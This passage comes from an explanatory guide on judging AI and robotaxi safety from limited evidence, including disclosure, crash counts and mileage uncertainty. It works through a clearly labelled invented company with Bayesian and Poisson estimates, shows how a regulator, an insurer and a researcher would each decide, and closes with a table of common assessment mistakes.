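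General warnings are even weaker evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A warning that most large companies give does little to distinguish the careful ones.

Marking developers down for publishing nothing can also hurt a careful small firm. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies using only what they had published, and acknowledged that a company might keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it. A ten-person robotics firm may test well but have nobody to write up the results. A small firm's results may also be too noisy to show how safe its product is. A self-driving fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has about a one in seven chance of looking at least twice as dangerous after 500,000 miles, so its managers could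 reasonably hesitate to publish.

It is fairer to ask every company for a few facts that are easy to provide, such as monthly mileage and a list of crashes, and to give weight only to a refusal. There are good reasons to require disclosure even if silence is weak evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research on US mines, where injuries fell after mining companies had to include safety records in their financial reports. Dranove and Jin report that hospitalizations for food-borne illness in Los Angeles County fell by 20% after restaurants had to post hygiene grades.

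### An invented robotaxi company

Marlow, an invented company, runs 120 driverless cars in one American city and wants to expand to 400. It publishes no safety evidence and has refused a direct request for its mileage. An assessor collects everything available for March to August.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Software version | Exposure | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 federal crash filings | Marlow | Redacted | All driverless miles | The cars crash no more often than people |
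| Registration list and sightings of the cars | The state and volunteers | All | Suggests 500,000 to 1.2 million miles, probably 800,000 | The same claim, as the denominator |
| 200 hailed rides | A university team | Version 8 | 160 encounters with pedestrians at crosswalks | The cars yield to pedestrians by day and night |
| A petition, a federal investigation and nine news stories | Various | Unknown | One crash in July | None, because the crash is already in the federal filings |
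| Refusal to give mileage | Marlow | None | None | Weak evidence on the crash rate |

Four of the 15 filings are updates, which leaves 11 crashes. The assessor judges from the speeds and damage that six were serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. Six crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles is a rate of 7.5 per million miles, with a range of 5 to 12 because the mileage is uncertain. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would still have six or more such crashes in 800,000 miles about 11% of the time.

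The assessor uses the same three groups of companies as before. Based on the second row of the table on silence, Marlow's refusal raises the probability that the company belongs in the worst group from 25% to 32%. To account for the crashes, the assessor multiplies each group's probability by the Poisson chance of exactly six crashes in 800,000 miles. This chance is 0.5% for the best group, 6.1% for the middle group and 15.9% for the worst. After rescaling so that the three results add up to 100%, the worst group has a probability of 62%.

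That figure depends heavily on the mileage, the crash count and the starting probabilities. With 500,000 miles it would be 85%, and with 1.2 million it would be 24%. If the assessor had missed three updates and counted nine serious crashes, it would be 93%. An assessor who began with 40%, 50% and 10% would end with 39% for the worst group.

On the rides, Marlow's cars failed to yield in 3 of 40 encounters at night and in none of 120 by day. If the cars were equally likely to fail by day and at night, all three failures would fall at night only about 1.5% of the time. The true failure rate at night could be from 2% to 20%.

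The regulator keeps the fleet at 120 cars, requires a person in each car at night, and orders Marlow to hand over its odometer readings within ten days. The extra 280 cars would drive about 300,000 miles a month. If Marlow is in the worst group, those cars would have about 2.4 police-reportable crashes a month, compared with 1.2 for human drivers over the same distance. A short delay costs Marlow some fares but lets the regulator replace the weakest number in the analysis with a measured one. If the readings show 1.2 million miles, the probability returns to roughly where it began, and the regulator can lift the fleet limit while keeping the night condition.

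**The insurer** estimates 6.5 crashes per million miles by averaging the three groups' rates, weighted by their probabilities. It adds one standard deviation for uncertainty, raising the estimate to 8.4. If each crash costs it $20,000 on average, the price is about 17 cents a mile. The insurer requires monthly odometer data and excludes driverless trips at night until Marlow passes a repeat of the crosswalk test. Verifying 1.2 million miles would cut the price to about 13 cents.

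The researcher can publish the ride results with the dates and software version. They can also report that Marlow had an estimated 5 to 12 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers, and that chance could explain the difference. Saying that Marlow is twice as dangerous as a human driver would overstate the evidence. The researcher should give the 62% only alongside the starting probabilities, because readers may reasonably disagree with those probabilities.

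Removing one piece of evidence at a time shows which ones matter.

| Evidence removed | Regulator | Insurer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's refusal | Same restrictions; the probability falls from 62% to 56% | The price falls by less than half a cent | Same claims |
| Hailed rides | Keeps the fleet limit, drops the night condition | Drops the night exclusion | Publishes only the crash estimate |
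| Mileage estimate | Keeps both restrictions until it has the odometer readings | Refuses to quote | Publishes the crash count without a rate |
| Federal crash filings | Keeps the night condition, allows growth by day | Quotes 14 cents, subject to seeing past claims | Publishes only the ride results |

The mileage affects all of the decisions, while Marlow's silence hardly affects any. The insurer's refusal to quote without a mileage estimate is reasonable, because otherwise Marlow would save money by making its mileage harder to estimate. The insurer couldn't use the crash count without an estimate, and its formula would give a price of about 14 cents instead of 17.

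### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Counting one crash several times | Several items share a date, a street or a report number |
| Comparing counts without exposure | The company with the largest fleet always looks worst |
| Using the wrong miles | The source gives "autonomous miles" without mentioning supervision |
| Treating a redaction as an admission | The company redacts everything, including harmless crashes |
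| Treating a lack of reports as safety | Nobody can name who would have reported a failure |
| Judging old software | The evidence has no date or version |
| Rewarding paperwork | The score counts documents and ignores what they contain |
| Claiming too much precision | The conclusion is a single number, and nothing is listed that would change it |
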